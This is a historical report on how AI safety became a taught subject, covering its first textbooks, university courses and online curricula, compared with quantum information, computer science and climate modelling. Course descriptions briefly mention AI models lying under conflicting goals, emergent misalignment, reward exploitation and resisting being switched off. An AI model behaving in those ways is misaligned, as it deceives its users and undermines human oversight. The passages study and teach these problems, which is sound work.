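The *Atlas* has no fixed edition, and its authors date it to 2024. Students read early chapters in 2023, but the team described the text as about half finished when they first applied for funding. Hendrycks's textbook was online by May 2024. The bookseller Schweitzer lists the hardback as published on 31 December 2024, the copyright page gives 2025, and the recommended citation on the book's website uses 2024. This report dates the book to 2024 because anyone could read all of it by the middle of that year.

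The printed book therefore came out about seven months after the online one. *Machine Learning Safety* was also late. Huang's group announced it for December 2022 in the University of Liverpool's *News*, but Springer published it at the end of April 2023. Such delays are ordinary in academic publishing, but they matter more in AI safety than in most subjects because a few months can make a passage on the latest systems look old. In its 2025 application, the *Atlas* team cited OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 as reasons to work faster. Neither model existed when Hendrycks's text went online.

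Some lecturers were already teaching without a textbook. According to its *Resources* page, a 2020 University of Illinois course on dependable AI had no official textbook because the research was changing so quickly, and students would read published papers instead.

Hendrycks chose much of his textbook's content to last. Game theory and safety engineering will look much the same in ten years, whatever happens to language models, but his chapters on how AI works and on AI regulation will age sooner. The free online course that now accompanies the book is an "abridged and updated version" of it, according to Hendrycks's website, so the text needed revising within about two years.

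Grey and his colleagues preferred to describe current research and keep rewriting. By 2025 they admitted that keeping up had become increasingly difficult. They estimated that updating one section took at least 20 hours. Each chapter has three to five sections, so updating all nine chapters once would take at least 540 to 900 hours, or up to about half a year of full-time work, and the project had one full-time worker. Readers rated the newer chapters 4.2 out of 5 on average and the older ones 3.7. Practice may explain some of the difference, since Grey and his colleagues thought they had become better writers. They had also begun using AI tools to sift through hundreds of sources for each new chapter.

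An online book is easier to correct than a printed one, but it is also easier to abandon. If funding for the *Atlas* ran out, the website could stay up for years and look current to a beginner, whereas a reader of a printed book can at least see how old it is.

### Books since 2024, and books in Chinese

Publishers have since released more textbooks, mostly on neighbouring subjects. *Trustworthy AI* (Dignum, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2026) explains how ethics, governance and responsible AI differ, and teaches students to reason about real cases rather than follow rules. It counts as an AI safety textbook if AI ethics is part of the field, but it came out too late to change either date.

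Jiang, Ma and Wu's *Artificial Intelligence Data and Model Safety* (2025) covers attacks on AI systems and their training data, and defences against those attacks. The three work at Fudan University in Shanghai and had already published a Chinese textbook with the same title. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a book on AI *anquan* may cover only security. Like Huang and his co-authors, the Fudan group cover one part of the field well.

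A Chinese translation of the *Atlas*, which covers the broader subject, could appear soon if someone pays for it. Its authors put Mandarin first among the languages they hoped to add, and planned to have a professional translator check technical terms. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Atlas* (2025), a directory entry last updated in July 2026, still lists English as the only language.

### Quantum information

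Michael Nielsen and Isaac Chuang published *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information* in 2000. The University of Queensland called it the world's first graduate textbook on the subject in a press release, *UQ researcher co-authors world-first quantum computation textbook* (2000). Nielsen worked at the university, so it had an interest in making that claim, and earlier books on the subject existed.

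At least two introductory textbooks on quantum computing appeared in 1998. Colin Williams and Scott Clearwater's *Explorations in Quantum Computing* came with software for simulating small quantum computers, and Gennady Berman and three co-authors wrote *Introduction to Quantum Computers*. A third book from that year, *Introduction to Quantum Computation and Information*, has a textbook's title but is a collection of chapters by different specialists, edited by Hoi-Kwong Lo, Sandu Popescu and Tim Spiller. The physicist Daniel James, reviewing Nielsen and Chuang's *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information* in *Physics Today* in 2001, described all three as shorter and more introductory than that book, and as lacking its scope and depth. By a lenient definition of a textbook, quantum information therefore got its first ones in 1998.

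The first quantum computing textbook dates from either 1999 or 2000. Jozef Gruska, a computer scientist, published *Quantum Computing* in 1999, and Nielsen and Chuang's book followed in 2000. On the *Endorsements* page of Nielsen's website, Charles Bennett called the later book a physics counterpart to "the computer science perspective of Gruska's 1999 text", which suggests that he regarded both as textbooks. Michael Freedman, a mathematician then at Microsoft, called Nielsen and Chuang's book the first comprehensive study of quantum computation, and said that until then even assembling the essential material had been a challenge. Endorsements are generous, but Bennett also thought that a student with a good undergraduate background could work through the book alone in a year and then start research, which is about as much as a first textbook can be expected to offer.

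By a strict definition, quantum computing got its first textbook in 2000, because Nielsen and Chuang wrote theirs for physicists, computer scientists and mathematicians alike. James confirms that the book assumes minimal knowledge of quantum theory and computing, brings readers up to what was then current research, and includes problem sets. Nielsen said he wrote it because people were arriving from several disciplines and needed all the key background in one place, and because computer scientists struggled with physicists' introductions to quantum mechanics. Hendrycks gave a similar reason for his own textbook more than two decades later.

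Nielsen and Chuang were also writing about a fast-changing field. Peter Shor wrote in his endorsement that it was already too big for one book. James listed several topics they had treated briefly or left out, but he did not blame them, since nobody could tell which topics would be popular in a few months. The book concentrated on theory and kept the experiments to a single chapter, and James thought readers would have the background to follow later developments. Cambridge University Press reissued it in 2010 for its tenth anniversary, and students still use it.

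Nielsen said in 2000 that he and Chuang had thought quantum information "mature enough" for a book of lasting value. The proof that a quantum computer can factor numbers efficiently stays true however the hardware changes. AI safety has few results of that kind, so its textbook writers have to either borrow durable ideas from other fields or describe experiments on systems that companies will soon replace. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought textbooks record what a community has already agreed on. If so, AI safety had less to record in 2024 than quantum information had in 2000.

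### Computer science

The earliest teaching text for modern computing was *Planning and Coding of Problems for an Electronic Computing Instrument*, a set of reports that Goldstine and von Neumann wrote in 1947 and 1948. The reports taught people to program a machine that their group at Princeton was still building. They explained how to draw a program as a flow diagram, then worked through problems of increasing difficulty, including sorting a list of numbers. They circulated widely among people building computers elsewhere. Computer science's lenient date is 1948, when the last instalment came out.

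By a strict definition, the first computing textbook was *The Preparation of Programs for an Electronic Digital Computer*, published in the early 1950s by Maurice Wilkes, David Wheeler and Stanley Gill. They had built and programmed EDSAC, a stored-program computer at Cambridge that began working in 1949. The book taught readers to assemble a program largely from subroutines, short pieces of code for common jobs such as working out a cosine, which a laboratory could write once, test and keep in a library. It also printed the Cambridge library so that newcomers could see finished examples.

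The book by Wilkes and his co-authors covered enough for computing in the early 1950s. It taught newcomers from the basics, and most of them wanted to use a computer. Anyone who wanted to build one, or to learn what Turing had proved no computer could do, had to look elsewhere. The book dealt mainly with one machine, but few laboratories had more than one, and the idea of a subroutine library also worked on other machines.

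The first volume of Donald Knuth's *The Art of Computer Programming*, published in 1968, is a poor marker for the first computer science textbook. By then computer science was an established university subject, and students had been learning from other books for years. A reader who expects a textbook to treat algorithms in general might still prefer this much later date. Knuth used an imaginary computer for his examples and calculated how many steps each method takes.

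### Climate modelling

Richardson's *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* is the founding book of climate modelling, but it reports his own research, much of it untested. Weather forecasters wrote the first textbooks on his method. Philip Thompson, an American meteorologist who had worked on the early computer forecasts, published *Numerical Weather Analysis and Prediction* in 1961. It taught students how to turn the equations of motion into arithmetic for a computer, which climate modellers also needed to do. On a lenient count, then, climate modelling got its first textbook in 1961.

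For the next 25 years, climate modellers learned from weather textbooks, research papers and colleagues. George Haltiner and Roger Williams published a fuller account of numerical forecasting in 1980. A 1977 volume in the series *Methods in Computational Physics* had long chapters on models of the atmosphere's circulation, but its contributors, like Yampolskiy's, wrote for specialists.

By a strict definition, the first climate modelling textbook was *An Introduction to Three-Dimensional Climate Modeling* (1986), by Warren Washington of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research and Claire Parkinson of NASA. It brought together subjects that climate modellers need but weather textbooks leave out. A forecaster can treat the temperature of the sea as fixed for a few days, but over decades the oceans warm, sea ice melts, and the exchange of energy with space determines the result. The book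 starts with the physics of the climate system, then covers the equations, the methods for solving them, and the models' findings.

Its title is a warning, however, because not all climate models are three-dimensional. Soon afterwards Ann Henderson-Sellers and Kendal McGuffie published *A Climate Modelling Primer*, which starts with the simplest kind. Such a model sets the sunlight that the Earth absorbs equal to the heat that it radiates:

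$$\frac{S(1-\alpha)}{4} = \sigma T^4$$

Here *S* is the strength of sunlight at the Earth's distance, about 1,361 watts per square metre, α is the share that the Earth reflects, about 0.3, σ is a physical constant, and *T* is the temperature. Solving for *T* gives about 255 kelvin, or −18 °C. The real surface averages about 15 °C, mainly because gases in the atmosphere absorb outgoing heat, so students learn in a few lines why a model needs an atmosphere. Henderson-Sellers and McGuffie then add complexity until they reach three-dimensional models.

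The *Primer* is the better introduction to the whole range of models, and a strict reader could prefer it to Washington and Parkinson's book. But the large modelling groups already relied mainly on three-dimensional models, and the two books appeared so close together that the choice hardly affects the date of the first textbook.

### The dates

| Field | Lenient first textbook | Strict first textbook |
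|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Varshney, 2022 | Hendrycks, 2024 (printed edition dated 2025) |
| Quantum information | Williams and Clearwater, 1998 | Nielsen and Chuang, 2000 |
| Computer science | Goldstine and von Neumann's reports, 1948 | Wilkes, Wheeler and Gill, early 1950s |
| Climate modelling | Thompson, 1961 | Washington and Parkinson, 1986 |

The strict date for AI safety holds even if Hendrycks's book is judged too thin on technical research, because choosing the *Atlas* instead gives the same year. The date for climate modelling depends on whether a weather textbook counts. Thompson's book taught the method that defines the field, but not how the climate works.

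## First university courses

Libraries keep textbooks, but a department can drop a course after one term and delete its web page. A field may therefore have been taught at universities before its earliest known course.

To count as a field's first, a credit course must also devote most of its teaching to the field and require students to do assessed work on the material. These conditions exclude courses that only touch on the subject and talks that students just attend.

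### Near misses

Student groups run many of the introductions to AI safety on campuses. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student group, offers an eight-week reading group called *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026). Small sections led by experienced teaching assistants meet weekly to discuss subjects such as deceptive models and badly specified rewards. Participants have no work between meetings and earn no credit, so, like the AGI safety programme that started in Cambridge, England, it is a structured curriculum rather than a university course.

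Stanford's *CS 521* (2018) is harder to classify because it was a speaker series. Dorsa Sadigh, who had recently finished her doctorate at Berkeley, ran it that spring as a weekly seminar on AI safety with eight talks. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, explained how to train a system when nobody can write down a simple measure of success, and a California Supreme Court justice spoke on why governments would find it nearly impossible to regulate AGI. Other speakers came from Lyft, Google and Toyota. Students could earn credit by attending six of the eight sessions between the first and the last.

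Stanford listed the seminar CS 521 and gave credit for it, so it meets the literal definition of a credit course. But students only had to attend, so it fails the condition on assessed work. Seminars can meet that condition, since some later ones on AI safety graded students on debates, experiments and research papers.

Courses on AI ethics are the ones most often mistaken for early AI safety courses. Harvard's *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) met on four Monday evenings and opened with the question of whether computers can think like people. *PAVS 4500 (004): How will Artificial Intelligence change Humanity?* (Evans 2018), a University of Virginia seminar limited to 15 students, was about the future of society. The two main books for its first part were Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a founding book of AI safety, and Yuval Noah Harari's history of humankind,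 *Sapiens*. Students wrote one paper on how AI had already affected society and another on how people might adapt to intelligent machines.

### Columbia's course, session by session

The hardest case is *AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy*, which Chad DeChant taught in Columbia University's computer science department in spring 2018. The prerequisite was an advanced course in AI or a related subject. Students wrote a paper, completed a research or coding project and took a final exam, so the course easily meets the conditions on credit and assessment. Whether it was mostly about safety depends on how one counts the sessions.

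Columbia University's schedule shows 27 sessions held before the students' final presentations, not counting one cancelled because of snow. The 27 sessions are sorted by main subject below.

| Main subject | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Sessions with "safety" in the title | 2 |
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | 4 |
| Explaining a model's decisions | 1 |
| Regulation, policy and economics | 6 |
| Fairness, bias and predictive policing | 4 |
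| Machine morality, rights for AI, and the good life | 5 |
| National security and autonomous weapons | 2 |
| Introductory sessions, and one that mixed policy with bias | 3 |

In the first of the two safety sessions, students read "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and a paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which a machine starts out unsure what a person wants and must infer it from their behaviour. Jeannette Wing gave the second session, on formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a program meets its specification. The two sessions make up 7 per cent of the course, or about one week of the term.

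The two named safety classes and the four sessions on Bostrom make up six of the 27 sessions, or 22 per cent, and counting explainability makes seven. Three of the sessions on machine morality dealt with how to build machines that behave well, which is close to alignment. Including those brings the total to ten, still well under half. Economics and regulation took six sessions, as many as Bostrom and the two safety classes combined.

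DeChant's course covered safety alongside ethics and policy, as its title indicated. Berkeley had already offered a narrower course, which is evidence against the argument that in early 2018 there was too little technical work to fill a term and a safety course had to include material from related subjects.

### Berkeley, 2016

The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group led by Stuart Russell, lists three graduate courses in a progress report (CHAI, 2020). Russell and the roboticist Anca Dragan taught "Human-Compatible AI" in spring 2016. Russell and Andrew Critch taught "Safety and Control for Artificial General Intelligence" in autumn 2018. In spring 2020, Russell taught "Foundations for Beneficial AI" with the philosophers Lara Buchak and Wesley Holliday and the economist Shachar Kariv.

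"Human-compatible" is Russell's term for machines that try to do what people want while remaining uncertain what that is, so the 2016 course title refers to the alignment problem without using the word "safety". The experience of one student, Jaime Fisac, supports this reading. CHAI reports that he became interested in the centre's work when he attended the course as a doctoral student. He went on to co-write papers on assistance games, in which a robot and a person share a goal that only the person knows.

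There is less evidence for this course than for Columbia's, because the progress report gives only each course's title, number, term and teachers. The research centre was also describing its own influence, which gave it a motive to count generously. Still, a graduate course with that title, taught by two researchers who worked on this problem, is much more likely than not to have been mostly about it. The first AI safety course therefore dates from 2016. If the title is considered too vague, the date is 2018, when Columbia's course ran in the spring and Berkeley's course on AGI in the autumn.

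Berkeley's first course ran in spring 2016, slightly before the field's take-off, as "Concrete Problems" appeared that June. A course can start this early because it needs only one or two lecturers and some interested students. These courses also share the number CS 294, which Berkeley uses for special topics that change from term to term, so a professor could teach something new without a lasting commitment from the department.

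### How the courses spread

Few other universities followed for several years. The lecturer who opened a graduate course on alignment in the winter of 2024 believed that it was only the fifth time a major university had taught the subject as a regular course, and that three of the other four had started in the previous six months. The count is too low if Berkeley's three courses qualify, but the timing puts a cluster of new courses in the second half of 2023, within about a year of ChatGPT's release.

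That lecturer had to decide how to teach about systems that did not yet exist. The first half of the course covered idealised systems, such as a planner that always finds the best route to its goal, or a reasoner that considers every computable explanation of what it sees and favours the simpler ones. No real system works this way, but students can prove things about these models, then change an assumption and check whether the conclusion still holds. The second half covered methods for language models, including training on human feedback and research into what happens inside a network.

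The lecturer used discussions of published papers to teach well-documented topics, and lectured on the rest because their main ideas were scattered across the internet in forms that were hard to absorb or evaluate. Grey and his colleagues gave almost the same reason for writing the *AI Safety Atlas*. The lack of a textbook was therefore affecting courses shortly before the first general textbooks appeared.

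By autumn 2024, AI safety teaching had begun to resemble that of an ordinary university subject. Stanford (2024) listed CS120, a course on the technical side of safe AI, with weekly quizzes, compulsory attendance and a project worth a third of the grade. Students could write a literature review or a set of policy recommendations instead of running experiments, which opened the course to people from other subjects. Sessions covered reward functions, attacks on models, interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors. Nearly all of the sessions would count as safety, unlike those at Columbia six years earlier.

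The following spring, Peter Henderson's course at Princeton University, *COS 598A* (2025), trained students to judge research. Each week two panels debated recent papers. One student presented the paper, two argued for accepting it, as if reviewing for a conference, and two argued against. Students arguing against a paper had to say which experiments were missing, not just call the existing ones unconvincing. The rest of the class scored the paper before and after the debate to see whether the arguments had changed any minds. Debates counted for 35 per cent of the grade, participation for 15 and a group project for 50. This is useful practice in a field where many results first appear as preprints, without formal review.

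Other universities have since offered their own courses. Stanford's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* emphasizes stating ideas formally and covers the question of why an operator could not simply switch off a machine that misbehaved. Daniel Brown's *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment* at the University of Utah starts from human-in-the-loop machine learning, including how systems infer preferences, and students carry out a research project.

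Some lecturers teach the subject without sharing the field's main worry. Slides for a UC San Diego lecture on existential risk compare the case for worrying about AI with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. They also describe the plan to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning as a "surprisingly naïve idea". A course can therefore add to the spread of AI safety teaching without recruiting students to the field.

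The same few people appear in several of these courses. Sadigh had worked with Russell's group before she ran the Stanford seminar. Fisac, the student from the 2016 course, became a professor at Princeton and spoke in Henderson's class in March 2025. Boaz Barak had spoken in the same class two weeks earlier, and that September he started his own course at Harvard.

### What Harvard's staff learned

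Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) was a graduate course with thirteen weekly sessions on subjects from model training to military uses of AI. Its instructor, Boaz Barak, wanted students to run experiments as well as read about them, so most weeks had a suggested experiment. In the week on deception, for example, it was to show how impossible tasks or conflicting goals lead a model to lie.

Barak's team received 274 expressions of interest, more than the course had places for, and selected students partly through a preliminary homework. Applicants had to reproduce emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

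For the midterm assignment, students recreated one of five published papers and extended it slightly, such as by testing the result on another model. For the final project, they wrote a paper of five to ten pages and presented a poster, usually in groups of two to four. Barak reimbursed computing costs of up to about $50 a group for the midterm and $500 for the final project, though most groups spent much less.

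The head teaching assistant later judged that asking students to reproduce a paper's main figure worked well, because the task is hard to do but easy to check. It also gave academics a useful job, since many AI safety papers report that a method worked once, and university researchers have the time to find out when it fails. The assistant worried that AI tools might soon make such assignments too easy. Harvard had encouraged students to use those tools, and Barak told them to expect more ambitious projects as a result.

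Staff would change the timing first. They introduced the final project in early November, with papers due in early December, and in the course's first year they had not always written the marking criteria before setting the work. The assistant also doubted that the format would suit undergraduates, because it relied on students caring more about learning than grades. Running the course took a great deal of staff time, which other universities may find harder to provide than a similar syllabus.

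In Harvard's official evaluation (2025), the 35 students who rated the course overall gave it 4.43 out of 5, against a department average of 3.99. Feedback on their work scored 3.59, slightly below the department's average. Ten of the 32 who answered a question about difficulty found the course easy or very easy, and several asked for more technical lectures or problem sets. The high overall score is weak evidence of how an ordinary class would respond, because staff had picked these students for their interest and only about half of the 65 gave a rating.

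One student complained that the course treated "current industry work on AI safety as gospel". The schedule gives this some support, since eight of the ten guest lecturers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Barak himself worked at both OpenAI and Harvard. He disclosed this in the syllabus and invited students to raise any concerns with him, his staff or the university. The student also thought that posting nearly every class on YouTube discouraged people from saying anything controversial.

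A critic outside the university argued that courses with such close ties to OpenAI might dismiss the danger of the company's plans, in particular its aim of building AI that improves itself. Barak did spend a week on that subject, with readings on how quickly such improvement might happen. But many of the people who know most about current systems work at the companies that build them, so a lecturer who wants up-to-date speakers will find it hard to avoid ties to those companies.

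A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving invited academics at other universities to register their interest in running a version of the course, and said Coefficient Giving might contribute to administrative costs. Donors had already paid for the first general textbooks, so courses may also come to depend on donors.

### How much of this teaching exists

Nobody has published a full count of AI safety courses, but two studies from 2026 give partial evidence. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) surveyed safety curricula around the world and looked more closely at Japan. The Japanese government was pushing the subject strongly, but the survey found relatively few courses that taught students both to use AI systems and to evaluate their safety systematically.

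Tan and his co-authors therefore designed a seven-week graduate course at a private science and engineering university. It begins with machine learning, moves on to generative models and alignment, and ends with a paper on assessing and reducing a risk. One student's project became a peer-reviewed workshop paper at ICLR 2025. The end-of-course survey was positive, but it measured how much students felt they had learned, and the designers were reporting on their own course. They define safety broadly, including unreliable answers and bias as well as attacks on models, so the gap they describe would probably be wider under a narrower definition.

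*How AI Ethics is Taught* (Aljedaani and Parthasarathy, 2026) examined 955 publicly available syllabuses for AI-related courses at leading US universities. Only 83 (8.7 per cent) included any AI ethics, and most of those covered it in one or two sessions of a technical course.

The number of courses that teach AI safety could be higher or lower than 83, the number that covered ethics. The common topics in those 83 courses were algorithmic bias, privacy, transparency and social impact, and a student could study all of these without meeting the problem of a system that pursues the wrong goal. A course on proving that a neural network resists attack, on the other hand, teaches safety and may never mention ethics. The study does show that most AI courses make little room for questions about harm, even the familiar ones.

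Degree programmes are even rarer than courses. In 2019, King's College London and Imperial College London opened a government-funded centre for doctoral training in "safe and trusted" AI, where a cohort of doctoral students trains together. Its research focuses on logic-based methods for checking that systems behave correctly, so it covers one part of AI safety in depth. Berkeley's courses on advanced AI have not led to a comparable programme.

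### The older fields

Quantum information has a clear first course, while the dates for computing are approximate and climate modelling has no obvious one.

| Field | First credit course | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Berkeley, 2016 | Columbia or Berkeley, 2018 |
| Quantum information | Preskill at Caltech, 1997 | Feynman at Caltech, 1984 |
| Computer science | Aiken at Harvard, late 1940s | Cambridge diploma, early 1950s |
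| Climate modelling | No separate date | Taught within meteorology |

Preskill first taught his quantum computation course at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in the academic year 1997–98, according to his *Course Information for Physics 219/Computer Science 219 Quantum Computation*. It lasted two terms and covered quantum algorithms, cryptography, noisy channels and error correction, which protects fragile quantum data. He designed it for physicists, mathematicians, computer scientists and engineers, and tried to make it accessible to students who had not taken a course in quantum mechanics. He taught it again the next year with Alexei Kitaev, and by 2000–01 it lasted three terms.

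Preskill's lecture notes have lasted as long as many textbooks. The first six chapters, written for the course's first year, ran to 321 pages, and he was still revising the chapter on error correction in March 2026. The notes could be called quantum information's first teaching text, but the lenient date for the field's first textbook would still be 1998.

Another university may have taught a quantum computing course slightly earlier, in the rush that followed Shor's algorithm of 1994. A much earlier candidate was also at Caltech, where Feynman and the physicist John Hopfield were the main teachers of a 1982–83 course on computing and its physical limits, with guests including Charles Bennett (Hey 1999). Feynman first gave a course of his own in autumn 1983, called "Potentialities and Limitations of Computing Machines". His lectures from 1984 to 1986 became *The Feynman Lectures on Computation*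 (Hey and Allen), which includes quantum computers among many other topics in computer science.

Feynman's course holds roughly the same place in quantum information as DeChant's Columbia course does in AI safety. Both lecturers taught the new subject early, as part of a broader course. If DeChant's doesn't count as a first course because most of it covered other topics, Feynman's doesn't either.

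In computer science, the lectures at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School in the summer of 1946 were entirely about computers but led to no degree. Harvard was probably the first university to teach the subject for credit. Howard Aiken, who had designed the Harvard Mark I, an electromechanical calculator, was training graduate students there by the late 1940s. The year this teaching began is hard to fix because it grew out of Aiken's laboratory and the students took degrees in subjects such as applied mathematics.

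Cambridge is the safer choice if the first course has to lead to a qualification in the subject itself. In the early 1950s its Mathematical Laboratory began a one-year postgraduate diploma in numerical analysis and automatic computing. Students could practise on EDSAC and learn from the programming textbook that Wilkes, Wheeler and Gill had already written for it. But a strict reader may not count a postgraduate diploma as a degree course.

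In the early 1960s, Purdue University founded what is usually called the first computer science department in the United States. A department decides what its students must learn, appoints its own professors and awards its own degrees, so it matters more to a field than a single course. AI safety has research centres in several universities, but its teachers still work in departments of computer science, engineering or philosophy.

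Climate modellers mostly learned their trade in meteorology departments. At the University of California, Los Angeles, for example, Akio Arakawa and Yale Mintz built one of the early models of the atmosphere's circulation, and Arakawa taught students the numerical methods such models need. Weather forecasters use the same methods, so it is hard to say when a course on simulating the atmosphere became one on simulating the climate. Some students were probably studying climate modelling under its own name by 1986, when Washington and Parkinson published their textbook, because publishers seldom print a textbook that nobody will assign. The mid-1980s is therefore a plausible latest date for the first courses, but it is too uncertain to use in measuring how long the field took to get them.

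## Organised curricula outside universities

Harvard's 2025 course on AI safety had 65 students, while BlueDot Impact says more than 10,000 people have taken its free online courses. Most people who have studied AI safety in an organised way have therefore probably done so outside university courses.

*AI safety syllabus* (Leike, 2016) had a set order but no scheduled groups, and a structured curriculum needs both. Jan Leike, an AI researcher, wrote it for 80,000 Hours as a guide for undergraduates. Most of the reading came from standard textbooks on machine learning, statistics, game theory and similar subjects. He advised students to get a doctorate in something related to AI and to turn to safety in its last year or two. Despite its title, it was a reading list that students could start anywhere and stop at any time without anyone noticing. In April 2024, 80,000 Hours added a note sending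 readers to a newer set of readings from a course with groups.

Discussion groups usually meet on a schedule but read whatever somebody suggests that week. AI Safety Camp, which started in 2018, is harder to classify because it had groups and a timetable, but its participants worked on research projects instead of following a course of study.

### RAISE

An early attempt at a full curriculum began in 2017 with a LessWrong group in the Netherlands. Its founder, Toon Alfrink, first called it Accelerating AI Safety Adoption in Academia. In *Announcing AASAA* (2017), he estimated that the field had about 50 researchers. He blamed its small size partly on newcomers having to learn each idea from the paper that introduced it, with no one to answer questions. He wanted to make an online course and then use it to persuade universities to teach the subject.

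The project soon became Road to AI Safety Excellence, or RAISE. LessWrong's *Road To AI Safety Excellence* describes what Alfrink hoped students could do by 2020. Someone who had read a popular article on superintelligence would follow a link to lessons in probability, game theory and computability, then take a course that a computer could mark. Some assignments would be unsolved research problems, and a recruiter would search the answers for talent. Volunteers met weekly to turn papers into summaries and scripts, and Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, recorded the lectures.

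RAISE took on far more than its people could do. More than 80 volunteers signed up, but most did not show up consistently. The first pilot lesson took nine months, according to *Raising funds to establish a new AI Safety charity*. In his *RAISE post mortem* of November 2019, Alfrink wrote that the project never had more than two months' money, so he spent nearly all his time on overheads and reviewed little of the material. Work sped up only when the team moved into the EA Hotel, which gave them free lodging.

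Between 4 March and 22 April 2019, RAISE published eight lessons on inverse reinforcement learning, a way of inferring what people want from their behaviour. It also adapted Paul Christiano's writing on iterated amplification, a proposal for supervising hard tasks by splitting them into easier ones. *RAISE is launching their MVP* advised students to set aside a full day a week for each subject. Students worked through the ordered course alone and at their own pace.

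RAISE tested its lessons that April and found no positive result. In *Our plan for 2019-2020*, the team blamed the test. It had few participants, and nobody had measured what they knew beforehand, so the team could not tell what they had learned. The funder had allowed only a month. A research organisation then declined to continue funding RAISE, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on long-term risks, turned down an application. The team proposed to become consultants on AI safety education. One of the fund's grantmakers replied in public that this might be worse than the original plan, because his main worry had been that RAISE was telling people what to learn before it understood the problems. RAISE stopped work that June.

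Two years later, after seeing the Cambridge course described below, Alfrink added a note to his post-mortem. He had expected the difference between the two courses to be money or senior staff. He now thought the Cambridge organisers had differed by using existing papers and posts, while RAISE wrote its own lessons, and he was perplexed that nobody around him had thought of doing the same.

That explains why Cambridge was quicker, but choosing the right twenty or thirty readings from hundreds takes someone who knows the field. Critics of RAISE had doubted that its team had that knowledge. Richard Ngo, who chose the Cambridge readings, was working on alignment and was one of the people Alfrink thanked for helping RAISE.

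### The Cambridge programme

In 2020 the only regular AI safety event in Cambridge, England, was a discussion group. Newcomers came once, could not follow, and did not return, while the regulars kept explaining the same basics. That November Ngo, then a doctoral student, discussed the problem with Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge, the local group of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Ngo offered to put together a curriculum.

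Ten leaders of AI safety groups from around the world tried the curriculum from January to March 2021. They met in two groups of five, one led by Ngo and the other by Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher. The pilot was also teacher training, since the organisers wanted the participants to lead their own groups later. It had a set order, a schedule and groups, but gave no university credit. AI safety's first structured curriculum therefore dates from January 2021, or from 2019 if lessons without groups count.

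Ngo revised the readings, and applications for a second round opened in late May. Erwan expected about 50 applications but received 268 by one of his counts and 258 by another, and wondered whether lockdowns had made people keener on online programmes. He accepted 168 participants and had 28 volunteer facilitators to lead the discussions. Five of the facilitators took two groups each, making 33 groups of about five people.

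The organisers ranked participants by career stage and by knowledge of AI safety and machine learning, so that people in a group would start at roughly the same level. They then had to find a time for each group, but the scheduling website showed people in India only one hour of each day, and some participants thought they were giving their free hours for the first week only.

Ngo opened the programme in July with a talk on machine learning for people who needed it. Over the next seven weeks, participants spent about two hours each week reading and an hour and a half meeting on Zoom. They could then spend about ten hours over four weeks on an optional project. The seven weeks were planned to take roughly 25 hours and gave an overview of the whole field, whereas RAISE had asked for about ten full days on inverse reinforcement learning alone.

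In the version Ngo published at the end of 2021, the first half of the course explained why people worry about AGI, and the second half covered proposed solutions. One week was about how a system might come to have the wrong goals. Participants looked at systems that had exploited a badly written reward (the problem of outer alignment), then read an argument that a system trained on a good reward might still learn a different goal (the problem of inner alignment). They finished with Bostrom's version of Omohundro's argument about the intermediate goals that most systems would share. Another week covered training systems on human feedback, and another covered splitting up tasks so that people could check them.

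Ngo also split one week evenly between interpretability and MIRI's mathematical work on ideal reasoners. Later versions of the curriculum dropped the MIRI material.

### What the feedback can show

Of the 168 participants, 71 per cent attended at least three-quarters of the discussions. Open online courses often lose 80 per cent of their students, but they admit anyone, while the Cambridge organisers had chosen people who were already keen.

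The 83 people who filled in the final survey gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend the programme to a friend. They put their chance of a career in AI safety at 68 per cent, up from 57.5 per cent before they started.

That rise of about ten points is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants gave both numbers at the end, so the "before" figure relies on memory, and someone who has just enjoyed a course may underrate how interested they were before it. Erwan preferred this method to using the application forms because applicants have an incentive to sound committed. Only half the participants answered. If the other half had not changed their minds, the average rise would have been about five points. There was also no comparison group, so some of the change might have happened anyway.

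This kind of feedback is better for comparing the parts of one course, because the same people rated all of them. The readings scored 7.5, the projects 6.6 and the exercises 5.7. The exercises scored low because facilitators seldom asked about them and participants stopped doing them.

The critical answers are the most believable. Participants often wrote that they were still confused about inner and outer alignment, which were central to the course, and about two of the proposed solutions. Some also asked for the programme to become a university module. The organisers did not test what participants had learned. RAISE had tested its students and found no effect, while Cambridge asked participants how they felt and got positive answers, so the two results are weak evidence of which course taught more.

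### BlueDot Impact

Erwan and a colleague who had run the Cambridge reading group founded BlueDot Impact in 2022 to run the courses full time. The table's figures from 2022 onwards come from BlueDot Impact's *About us* page.

| Round or year | Participants |
|---|---|
| January to March 2021 | 10 |
| Summer 2021 | 168 |
| 2022 | 400 |
| 2023 | 900 |
| 2024 | 3,500 |
| Total by 2026 | more than 10,000 |

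The numbers since 2023 include people who studied biosecurity, so the total for AI safety is lower. The organisers say elsewhere that they offered 342 places on the 2022 alignment course. The other participants that year were probably on a separate governance course.

To grow this much, the organisers had to change how the courses ran. In 2022 they were still messaging friends at the last minute to find facilitators, and the logistics of a course took one person three months. They later hired teaching fellows who each lead five to ten groups, and wrote software to sort applications and form groups. The logistics then took about a fifth of one person's time. By November 2026, according to BlueDot Impact, a course took 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks.

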